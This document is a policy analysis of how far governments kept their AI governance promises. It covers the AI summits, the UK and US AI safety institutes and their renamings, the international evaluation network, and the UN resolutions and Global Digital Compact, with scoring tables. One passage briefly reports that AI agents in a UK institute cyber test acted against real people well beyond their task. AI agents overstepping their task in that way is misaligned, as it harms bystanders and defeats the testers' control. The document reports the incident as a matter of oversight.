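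This figure of just over half measures how many of the consultation participants' demands the summit met, not how many promises governments kept. Those demands included mandatory efficiency standards for AI, a public leaderboard ranking systems by environmental impact, and an international task force on job disruption. Governments had promised none of these beforehand, so leaving Paris without them would not have broken a pledge.

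An assessor can compare a summit's announcements with a list of demands as soon as the summit ends, but has to wait a year or two to check whether governments kept their pledges. A summit could therefore meet every demand on the list even if governments later broke every pledge. The launch of Current AI, for example, could have counted as a success on the first day, before the foundation had made any grants.

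The two measures nearly coincide on thresholds. The consultation found strong support for clear thresholds for oversight, and the ministers in Seoul had already planned their own proposals on them. An organisation could have presented thresholds as both a demand and a broken promise, a much stronger position than either alone.

Participants also called for a report card on companies' commitments. The Midas Project supplied one, but without the authority of a government behind it.

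The consultation was unusually large for an AI summit, and its results are a reasonable guide to what many interested people wanted, but not to what the public at large wanted, because most of the experts already worked on these issues. The Future Society also has a stake in the result, since it helped write the recommendations that it then used as its standard. A single percentage also depends on many judgements, such as how to score a demand that governments accepted in a weaker form, and whether an international scientific body should count for as much as a leaderboard.

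### Did the summits achieve more than their critics allow?

Critics of the AI summits tend to compare their results with what AI's risks require. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Euronews that the Paris declaration was weak and did not address security threats. That may be true, but it does not show what would have happened without any summits.

*Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a Blavatnik School of Government essay on the Bletchley summit, concedes that the British prime minister's public interview with Elon Musk was silly, but concludes that the summit was a very good idea and laid the foundations for later work. The essay considers it unquestionably good that governments and technology companies met to discuss how to manage the risks of AI. The British government had asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit,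 and the largest ones did.

Some of the praise comes from organisations that are usually critical. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the harms of automated systems, ask whether the summit was a missed opportunity. But they also credit it with bringing AI's environmental costs into international politics, where they think the subject will stay. The growth of the coalition on sustainable AI gives their view some support.

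Governments and experts also appear to agree more about what the risks are. Participants at a forum that Brookings and CEPS held in July 2026 saw views converging across several international meetings, and partly credited the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's first report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the shared concerns include biological weapons, job disruption and threats to individual autonomy. The participants spoke anonymously and work in this field, so they may overestimate the influence of reports that people like them read. Still, governments said at Bletchley that they wanted the scientific report to provide an agreed account of the risks, which did not exist before 2023.

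It is harder to know how much of the rest would have happened anyway. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, before the first summit, and other companies had their own reasons to follow, but a shared deadline probably hurried some of them. Bengio similarly told Computer Weekly at the time that the Seoul commitments were an important step forward but that regulation would have to accompany them.

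The summit series produced more than declarations, as its defenders say. It led to a respected scientific report, a new foundation and a good deal of cooperation that critics rarely mention. But almost everything governments delivered was a meeting, a publication or an organisation, and none of these required them to settle a disagreement or restrain anyone. Nobody can find the proposals on thresholds, which would have required ministers to state how much danger from an AI model is too much.

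## Have AI safety institutes done what they were created to do?

To set a threshold for severe risk, a government needs people who can measure what an AI model can do. Governments founded AI safety institutes largely to do this measurement. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the EU linked theirs in an international network. Both of the first institutes and the network have since changed their names, the American institute twice.

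The British institute has done most of what it was founded to do, but it still depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The American body is harder to judge, because its mission has changed and the US government keeps much of its testing secret. The network has slowly produced some useful technical guidance.

### What the founding documents promised

A founding document is more useful to a shadow reporter than a summit declaration because one government made the promises and one organisation has to carry them out. The UK government also presented its document to Parliament. On the day of publication, the technology secretary sent a copy to the chair of a House of Lords committee with a letter, Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023).

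In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and exchange information with companies, other governments and the public. Its first evaluations would probably cover four areas:

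- capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, such as help with cyber attacks or chemical weapons
- effects on society, including manipulation, bias and discrimination
- how well a system's safeguards hold up against attackers
- loss of control, for example if a system deceives its operators or copies itself

According to the same document, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify systems as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release them. So if a dangerous model reaches the public, that isn't enough to show that the institute broke a promise.

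The American institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, was created to carry out tasks from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The US Department of Commerce released the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, and based it on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute would test advanced models for risks, develop guidelines for evaluations, conduct research and help launch a global network, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024).

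In the annex to their Seoul declaration, leaders agreed to cooperate on safety science, and members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's mission statement (2024) lists four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each starts with "we plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". None has a date, so a monitor can ask only whether the work has begun and what came of it.

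### Early access to AI models

In 2023, Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced that leading AI companies would give the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute "priority access" to their models. In the institute's founding document later that year, the government said only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute, so that researchers could carry out "unhindered safety evaluations". UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that governments and companies then agreed at Bletchley on an ambition to test models both before and after release.

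Early in 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced that it had begun testing models before release. That April, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given it the early access Sunak had announced, and that Google DeepMind had gone furthest. Both accounts can be true, because the institute could have begun testing with a single company's model. The government had kept its written promise to seek access, but anyone who had listened to Sunak would have expected the institute to get it. A shadow report should therefore record both that several companies had not done what the prime minister said they would, and that the government had promised less in writing than it had announced.

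In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to list the models the UK AI Safety Institute had tested before release, describe the findings, say whether developers had changed anything as a result, and name any developer that had refused access. The request resembles the list of issues a treaty body sends to a state.

Access improved later that year. The British and American institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and of OpenAI's o1 in December. By 2026, early testing was the British institute's usual practice, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

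On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House also wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly wrote, but Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

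The US government reversed its position in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is also the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The three models were already public by then, so the institute could no longer run any pre-release tests it had missed.

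The British government did not cause this gap, so it would be unfair to mark the government down for it. But the episode exposed a weakness that had existed since 2023 and that a foreign government can now use. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, only new legislation could change that. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar criticism in 2024, arguing that voluntary access left companies in control of what the government's institute could examine.

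In August 2026, the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most activity around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs such tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains these changes. The founding document does not address the possibility that testing could itself cause harm, and a monitor who counted only completed tests would mark the institute down for a sensible pause.

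### Which results the institutes publish

The UK government argued in 2023 that states should provide "publicly accountable evaluations", partly because outsiders could not verify companies' tests of their own models. It promised to share its AI safety institute's findings with policymakers, companies, other countries and the public, where safe and appropriate.

The AI Security Institute does publish a good deal. Its website includes a study of how AI models persuade people, which appeared in the journal *Science*, and a comparison of closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In the comparison, recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a measured gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national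 institutes use.

These publications show that the institute does serious research, but they are weaker evidence that it tests each important model in time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, citing the annual report of the government department that runs it. Outsiders cannot tell from this total whether the flaws were serious or whether the companies fixed them. They also cannot check how long the testers had with a model, whether the testers could try it with its safeguards removed, or whether they ever advised a company to delay a release.

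Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a chemical weapon would be useful to someone trying to make one. But a table of models, dates of access, release dates and broad areas tested would give away very little. It would answer much of what the Commons committee asked and show which models the institute had received late or never.

Canada's institute, launched in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, has proposed a similar balance. Its 2026 paper for the network argued for maximum transparency about the purpose and method of an evaluation, and for withholding only sensitive details, such as test questions on biological or cyber threats and methods for getting around safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the argument.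 A Canadian organisation could check whether Canada's institute publishes the purpose and method of its own tests, and quote its paper if it does not.

The US government has moved in the other direction. Under the executive order of June 2026, which also created the voluntary 30-day access scheme, officials assess models' cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the process can catch errors. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for the tests, but did not disclose the text, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework,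 keeps details under wraps* (2026). It had still not released the document five weeks later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Liu proposes letting research centres that already do classified work for the government review the standards. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, and the agencies would keep the final decision. The public would not learn what the tests found, but someone other than the NSA could report on whether the tests were sound.

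### Staff and money

The UK government started with £100 million for the taskforce. It then promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until 2030, "subject to" the institute showing that it still needed the money. The founding document does not state the yearly amount, so a monitor would have to find it in the department's accounts and compare it with each later year's funding, adjusted for inflation.

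The staffing figures are easier to use. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It later reported more than 100, which passes the target but does not show whether it did so on time. It also described partnerships with 22 organisations in its first months. Recruitment matters because without people able to run the tests, the institute would fail at its main task even if every company cooperated, and it pays less than AI companies do.

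The American institute started with much less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget. The small budget helps explain why the institute has relied on partners for some of its work, though it did not break a promise.

In February 2025, the company Scale AI announced one of those partnerships, an agreement with the US institute to develop tests jointly. The first test, DualChem, appeared 20 months later. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The government chose the subject. This is the sort of testing the 2024 strategic vision described, and the project continued through both of the institute's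 renamings.

### What the network has done together

The network's members had carried out three joint testing exercises by July 2025, the last of them on AI agents. Under the mission statement, the work "may include" joint tests, so in this respect the members did more than they had strictly promised.

Shared guidance took longer, with members completing their first best-practice document around the time of their 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside a machine-learning conference. Written for independent evaluators, it explains how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The AI Security Institute notes that it builds on earlier guidance from NIST. Three members also published papers on open questions: Canada on disclosure, Singapore on testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, and France on what to prioritise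 when time and money are short.

These documents give useful guidance on how to test models, but they do not include members' findings on particular models or define what result would be too dangerous. A national institute could follow the guidance fully without sharing any of its results.

The network has made less progress on inclusion than on its other three priorities. It had the same ten members in 2026 as at its launch, and Kenya is the only African one. Industry and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, and anyone can read the guidance, but the members have shown little sign yet of the wider capacity-building they described in San Francisco.

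### How the institutes got their new names

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The AI Security Institute has changed less than its new name suggests. In the founding document, "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attack, which is much narrower than preventing harm from AI. If the institute had limited itself to that, it would have stopped most of its work. It has continued to study persuasion, which was on the original list of effects on society, and it still describes its purpose as helping to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". It also still does not want to become a regulator, and said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI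 development* (2026) that it was not seeking to "mandate requirements" for developers.

The American change went further. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and in June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The new centre would still test models, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against foreign regulation that the department considered unnecessary.

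The second American renaming seems to be mostly a change of vocabulary. Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), headed "The Era of Super Intelligence". By 12 October, the British institute was calling its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name alone does not show that the centre's work changed.

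The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It does not explain why "safety" was dropped, though the trade publication MLex put the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

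### Has a renamed body dropped its promise?

One argument for judging the institutes by their original mandates is that others relied on those mandates. Companies agreed to share models with bodies whose stated purpose was safety. Kenya and Singapore joined a network that the US government had helped to found on the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety. The US government changed its own institute's purpose less than seven months after the network's launch. If governments can escape a pledge by renaming the organisation responsible for it, founding documents commit them to very little.

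The opposing argument is that voters would have less power if every administration had to keep its predecessor's policies. The Conservative government that wrote the British mandate lost power in July 2024, and the official website now labels the document as the work of the previous government. Trump had campaigned on revoking the order behind the American institute. None of these mandates was a treaty, and the British one allows for change by stating that the institute "will adjust its activities within the scope of its headline mission".

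That sentence is a fair standard for judging the British case. The government can drop bias testing and still try to minimise surprise from advances in AI, so the change falls within the mission, even if many people regret it. The same would not be true if the institute stopped testing advanced models. The American case is harder to defend, because promoting innovation and defending US companies are separate goals that can conflict with safety testing. The US government was entitled to adopt those goals and did so openly, but it can no longer claim credit for the original promise.

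An election is also a weaker excuse for the network than for a single institute, because a government can rewrite its own institute's mandate alone, but the network's mission was a joint promise between governments. The members should explain together what has replaced it.

### How to score a pledge that a government rewrote

A monitor should keep the original text, with its date, and score the government against it until the day the text changed. Deadlines missed before that day should still count as missed. The monitor should then mark the old pledge "withdrawn" if the government announced the change and "abandoned" if the work simply stopped, and treat the new text as a separate pledge with no record. Scoring both texts keeps a government from erasing a failure by editing its published mandate, without treating every change of policy as a broken promise.

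Each clause needs its own score, because a new name rarely changes all of them.

| Original promise | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK: seek early access to models and test them | Regular testing since late 2024; access interrupted in September 2026 | Kept |
| UK: evaluate effects on society | Work on persuasion continues; the government ruled out a focus on bias in February 2025 | Partly kept, partly withdrawn |
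| UK: share findings where appropriate | Frequent research, but no full list of models tested | Partly kept |
| UK: maintain funding for the rest of the decade | Runs until 2030 | Too early to judge |
| US: test advanced models for risks | A chemistry benchmark is public; cyber assessments are classified | Impossible to judge from outside |
| US: develop guidelines for evaluations | NIST guidance exists, and the network builds on it | Kept |
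| Network: work towards common testing practices | Three joint exercises and a first guidance document | Kept |
| Network: include countries in all regions | Open guidance and some outside participants, but the same ten members | Partly kept |

The first score is generous because a promise to "seek" something is easy to keep. Sunak's public version was that companies would provide priority access, and the score against that would be "partly kept". The companies were responsible for the failures of early 2024, and the White House was responsible for the interruption in 2026.

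## What has followed from the UN's resolutions on AI?

Since 2024, the UN General Assembly's 193 member states have made promises about AI in three resolutions and in the Global Digital Compact. The UN has set up the bodies that governments promised in these texts. It is much harder to find out whether governments have changed anything at home, because none of the texts requires them to report on it.

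### What a General Assembly resolution binds anyone to do

The General Assembly cannot make law for its members, and under the UN Charter its resolutions are mostly recommendations to states. The main exceptions concern the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, appointments and new UN bodies. The Security Council can bind states. It held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That meeting was only a briefing.

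The verb in a clause usually shows who has to act. The Assembly is instructing UN officials when it "establishes" a panel or "requests the Secretary-General" to write a report, but it is only advising governments when it "encourages" or "calls upon" member states to do something.

Advice from the Assembly can still influence governments. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began as a non-binding resolution in 1948, and governments later turned much of it into treaties. According to the United Nations, the Assembly also adopted its first AI resolution without a vote, so no government can claim to have voted against it. But diplomats sometimes join a consensus while reading out reservations about particular clauses, so a shadow reporter should check the meeting record before holding a government to the text.

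The number before the slash in a resolution's name identifies the Assembly's session. Sessions begin each September, so the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 in the session that ran from September 2023 to September 2024. Several deadlines in these texts are set by session rather than by calendar date.

### The four main texts

The UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States led it and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), encourages governments to take 17 kinds of measures, from testing AI systems before deployment to labelling AI-generated content, "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities.

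In a much firmer clause, the Assembly called on all states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that nobody can operate without violating international human rights law, or that put human rights at undue risk. This clause does fairly well on the four-part test for whether outsiders can check a pledge, because it applies to each state separately and "cease" is a definite action. But it has no deadline, and police forces and intelligence agencies often don't disclose the systems they use.

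China led the second resolution, 78/311, with American support and over 140 sponsors, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. It is about capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need for AI. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), adopted on 1 July, encourages richer countries to offer training, joint research and more money. It sets a deadline only for the Secretary-General, who had to report by the end of the 80th session on the challenges developing countries face.

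Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* that September. In its chapter on AI, they committed to establish a scientific panel and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also said they would promote transparency, accountability and human oversight, and help developing countries build capacity. Governments set themselves many tasks to complete "by 2030" in the chapters on internet access, digital skills and data, but the AI chapter has no such date. The Compact's wording grew vaguer with successive drafts so that everyone could agree to it, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*.

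The fourth text, resolution 79/325, gave detailed instructions for the two promised bodies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years and publish a report each year. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Dialogue lasts up to two days and includes companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. All four texts leave out military AI.

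### The panel and the Dialogue

Promises to create a body or hold a meeting are easy to check, since either the panel exists or it doesn't. The main ones have this record:

| Promise | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on terms for the panel and the Dialogue | None, though the process had to start in the 79th session | Kept on 26 August 2025 |
| Appoint 40 experts to the panel | None | Kept |
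| Publish a yearly scientific report | Each year | First report presented in July 2026 |
| Hold the Dialogue in Geneva | 2026 | Kept on 6 and 7 July 2026 |
| Hold the Dialogue in New York | 2027 | Planned for 3 and 4 May |
| Submit options for financing AI capacity-building | 79th session, which ended in September 2025 | Apparently kept |
| Report on developing countries' challenges | 80th session, which ended in September 2026 | Unclear |
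| Review the Compact | 82nd session, from September 2027 | Not yet due |

*The Global Digital Compact Year 1*, a set of slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists a report by the Secretary-General under the initials "AICBFO", which presumably stand for AI capacity-building financing options. The Secretary-General's report on developing countries' challenges is harder to trace. The Assembly asked for it "within existing resources, processes and documents", so UN staff could have met the request with a few pages in a report on something else.

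Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. According to the panel's first report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, and the length of software task that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence. The Assembly had in any case asked for a report that was "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

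The panel has no mandate to judge whether governments are keeping their promises. It summarises existing research, so it can describe a risk without naming any ministry that promised to address it. Its planned brief on how well different governance instruments work may be more useful to shadow reporters.

The Dialogue also went ahead much as the Assembly had specified. It took place in Geneva alongside the ITU's AI summit, with co-chairs from a developing country (El Salvador) and a developed one (Estonia). Six months of consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

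It is less clear how many governments came. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part. A civil society account, the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), gives "over 100 countries" and some 2,200 participants. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That cannot be true if about 118 countries attended the New Delhi summit in February, since only around 75 UN members would then have been absent. Guterres may have meant a narrower kind of discussion. The Dialogue probably did reach governments that the AI summits had not, but the figure of 111 is not safe to quote until it is clear what it counts.

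The Assembly's president has named two UN ambassadors, Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, to co-chair the New York session. The dates come from EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

The Dialogue's future after 2027 is uncertain. Participants at the July 2026 Brookings and CEPS forum said the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. But the resolution provides for a meeting every year, although it names a place only for 2026 and 2027. It also lets the Assembly decide during the Compact's review whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms.

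As at the AI summits, the promises that governments kept were ones that somebody had the job of carrying out. UN staff, the two co-chairs and 40 volunteers from outside government did most of the work. Member states had to agree on the terms, approve the panel's members and attend meetings.

### What governments have done at home

There is no comparable record for the promises about national conduct. Neither of the 2024 resolutions requires governments to report on what they have done. In the Compact, governments promised to implement the text "within our own countries", but added that they would take account of different national realities and respect national policies. No government appears to have voluntarily sent the UN a list of the AI systems it stopped using after March 2024.

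Governments often talk about AI at the UN. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, it came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five statements four years earlier. But neither making a speech nor agreeing to resolution 78/265 is follow-through, although the Toronto analysts counted agreeing to the resolution as follow-through for the G20.

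Governments can also change their minds. In 2024 the United States introduced resolution 78/265, which stresses the urgency of a global consensus on safe AI. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that countries must not let their talks on AI "drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since a government can want shared technical standards and still oppose a global regulator. But an American organisation could reasonably ask which parts of the resolution its government still supports.

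A shadow reporter would have to build the national record from other sources. One is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which contains evidence on whether governments have implemented their AI policies, some of which overlap with the 17 measures in the American-led resolution. The clause on stopping harmful systems would be a better place to start, because it is the only one that clearly asks governments to give something up. An organisation could choose one system, such as a police force's facial recognition, and ask whether a court or data protection authority has found that it violates human rights. If one has and the police still use the system, they are ignoring what the Assembly asked of every member state.

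### Money for capacity-building

There is also little to check countries' funding against, though money should be easier to check than conduct. In the Chinese-led resolution, the Assembly encouraged countries to increase financing for AI capacity-building but gave no target, date or starting figure.

In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that would take account of an earlier recommendation for a Global Fund on AI. Guterres has since proposed one, which *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) puts at three billion dollars. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the fund and a capacity-building network among several initiatives that Guterres announced at the Geneva Dialogue. The network has advanced further, with centres nominated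 in more than twenty countries. The fund was still a proposal in late November, and no list of contributions to it appears to be public.

A shadow report could not describe the empty fund as a broken promise, because no government promised to pay into it. In the Compact, governments stressed the importance of more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and asked for options, which they seem to have received.

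People who would benefit from closing the gap have noticed it. On 8 July, the day after the Geneva Dialogue ended, 180 people, including 19 government representatives, met nearby to discuss AI governance. Participants in one group of sessions described financing as the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide between rich and poor countries.

In resolution 79/325, the Assembly encouraged states and private donors to help people from developing countries attend the Dialogue, through voluntary contributions that "are made public". Anyone can therefore ask the UN for the list of contributions before the New York session and track some of the money, though the amounts are probably small.

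### A finding of no progress

The harshest independent assessment came on 10 November 2026 from AI100, a study of AI based at Stanford University that publishes a general report about every five years. Its latest report found that international talks on AI safety had made no progress, according to *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that relies on the Japanese daily Yomiuri. The report described the results as fragmented and the declarations as neither legally binding nor effective as norms. It also found that discussions had moved from safety towards economic benefits, and that only cooperation between the United States and China could produce rules on AI's risks.

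Kommersant's headline misleadingly refers to a five-year cycle of talks. The talks began with the Bletchley summit in 2023, and five years is the gap between AI100's reports.

AI100's verdict of "no progress" fits the UN resolutions' record on rules that restrain anyone well, but it is too harsh for everything governments promised there, because they promised a panel and a forum and both exist. AI100 was assessing whether diplomacy had made AI safer, and a government can keep a modest promise without contributing much to that. The NYU Center on International Cooperation also reports that the two countries AI100 considers essential reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that autumn, which shows some ability to negotiate with each other.

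### How the Compact's review is meant to work

The Compact is the only one of the four texts with a built-in review. Governments agreed to hold a high-level meeting during the Assembly's 82nd session to assess progress. People usually call it the 2027 review, but it could be held in 2028, because the session runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Tanner and colleagues write that the New York Dialogue in May 2027 will coincide with the review, but on the Assembly's timetable the Dialogue comes first. Its co-chairs are to consult governments on priorities for AI governance and pass the results to the review.

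The follow-up before then mainly covers the UN's own work. Governments asked the Secretary-General for an "implementation map" to track progress, and a working group of UN bodies drew it up. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes the map in *ITU outlines progress on Global Digital Compact implementation* as an internal framework for how UN agencies will work together, with common milestones and monitoring tools.

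The UN also publishes a progress page for the review, *Follow-up and review action 13*. It lists a milestone, a deadline and a status; the AI summits have no similar tracker. The milestone is for UN staff to begin collecting data by 30 June 2026 for a progress report by the Secretary-General. A reader in Kenya could use the page to check whether UN staff are on schedule, but not to find out what the Kenyan government has done about transparency in AI.

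Civil society has been promised access to the review, which is to take place "with the input and meaningful participation of all stakeholders", but there is no procedure for this yet. Between September 2026 and September 2027, two co-facilitators appointed by the Assembly's president will lead consultations on how the meeting will work. They could invite written evidence on individual governments, limit civil society to short speeches, or do something in between. Organisations that want to submit shadow reports should therefore lobby the co-facilitators now, because once the rules are settled there may be no way to submit one.

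They don't have to wait for those rules before writing. The Secretary-General's staff are supposed to be collecting data already, and the co-chairs of the New York Dialogue must take "contributions from other stakeholders" into account in their consultations. Neither the staff nor the co-chairs have to reply to what they receive, and they have no mandate to publish findings on a single country. A UN human rights treaty body has that mandate, at least where AI affects a right in its treaty.

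Schoemaker, who leads work on digital technology at a policy centre of the United Nations University, thinks the most important decision is how broad the review will be. A broad review could compare the Compact with other arrangements, such as the G7's code for AI developers and the new China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. A narrow one would go through only the Compact's paragraphs and be "accurate, uncontested and irrelevant" to everything around it.

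A narrow review would have some advantage for shadow reporting, because monitors find out which promises governments kept by going through a text paragraph by paragraph. A debate about all of global AI governance would give governments many other things to discuss. But a narrow review would help only if it looked at governments one at a time, and so far nothing suggests that it will.

Schoemaker also proposes peer review, in which governments assess one another. The Universal Periodic Review already does this for human rights, and the International Monetary Fund regularly examines its members' economies. Schoemaker argues that such reviews have changed how states behave without being binding, and that digital governance has nothing like them. If governments added peer review to the Compact, civil society would have an official national account to respond to.

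### The read-out by five coalitions

Five civil society coalitions have already jointly assessed one part of this process, the Geneva Dialogue. They were MAP-AI, the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and civil society groups from the Gender in Digital Coalition. On 31 July 2026, they published the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which draws on what their members heard and experienced at the Dialogue. It makes recommendations under each of the Dialogue's four themes and nine more on procedure. The coalitions' immediate aim was to influence the co-chairs' summary of the meeting.

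The coalitions called the Dialogue an important start and named three gaps. They said that women, Indigenous Peoples and others did not have enough of a voice, that discussion of human rights was uneven across themes, and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage with each other directly.

These criticisms concern something the Assembly promised, since it set up the Dialogue for "open, transparent and inclusive discussions". Some of the procedural recommendations show what went wrong in practice. The coalitions asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice of panel changes, and a way for attendees who never get the floor to contribute. Participants at the 8 July meeting also complained that the UN had not kept its promise to show how outside contributions shape the outcome. With 1,500 submissions, this is worth checking, and the co-chairs could help by publishing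 a table of the main proposals and saying which ones they used.

The read-out, written three weeks after the meeting ended, reasonably covers how the UN ran it and what the coalitions wanted from the next one. It is not a shadow report on governments, however. The coalitions did not name any government that had failed to do something, and most of their recommendations, such as mandatory impact assessments and binding standards across the AI industry, go well beyond what governments have promised.

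The coalitions came closest to shadow reporting in a passage on AI "red lines". They cited the American-led resolution of 2024 in support of clear prohibitions or moratoria on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, and wrote that the resolution "explicitly" states this. That overstates the text, in which the Assembly called on states and others to stop using such systems but did not mention prohibitions or moratoria. The exact wording matters because a government accused of breaking a commitment will check it. The coalitions also listed several uses they consider unacceptable, including mass biometric surveillance and harmful social scoring. If they added evidence of which governments still use each one, they would have most of a shadow report.

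### The Bridgetown summit

The most recent UN meeting on AI safety produced several demands but, as far as press reports show, no collective pledges by member states. Barbados and the UN hosted the special summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. It issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of specialised AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

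At the summit, Guterres asked member states for a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help implementing these.

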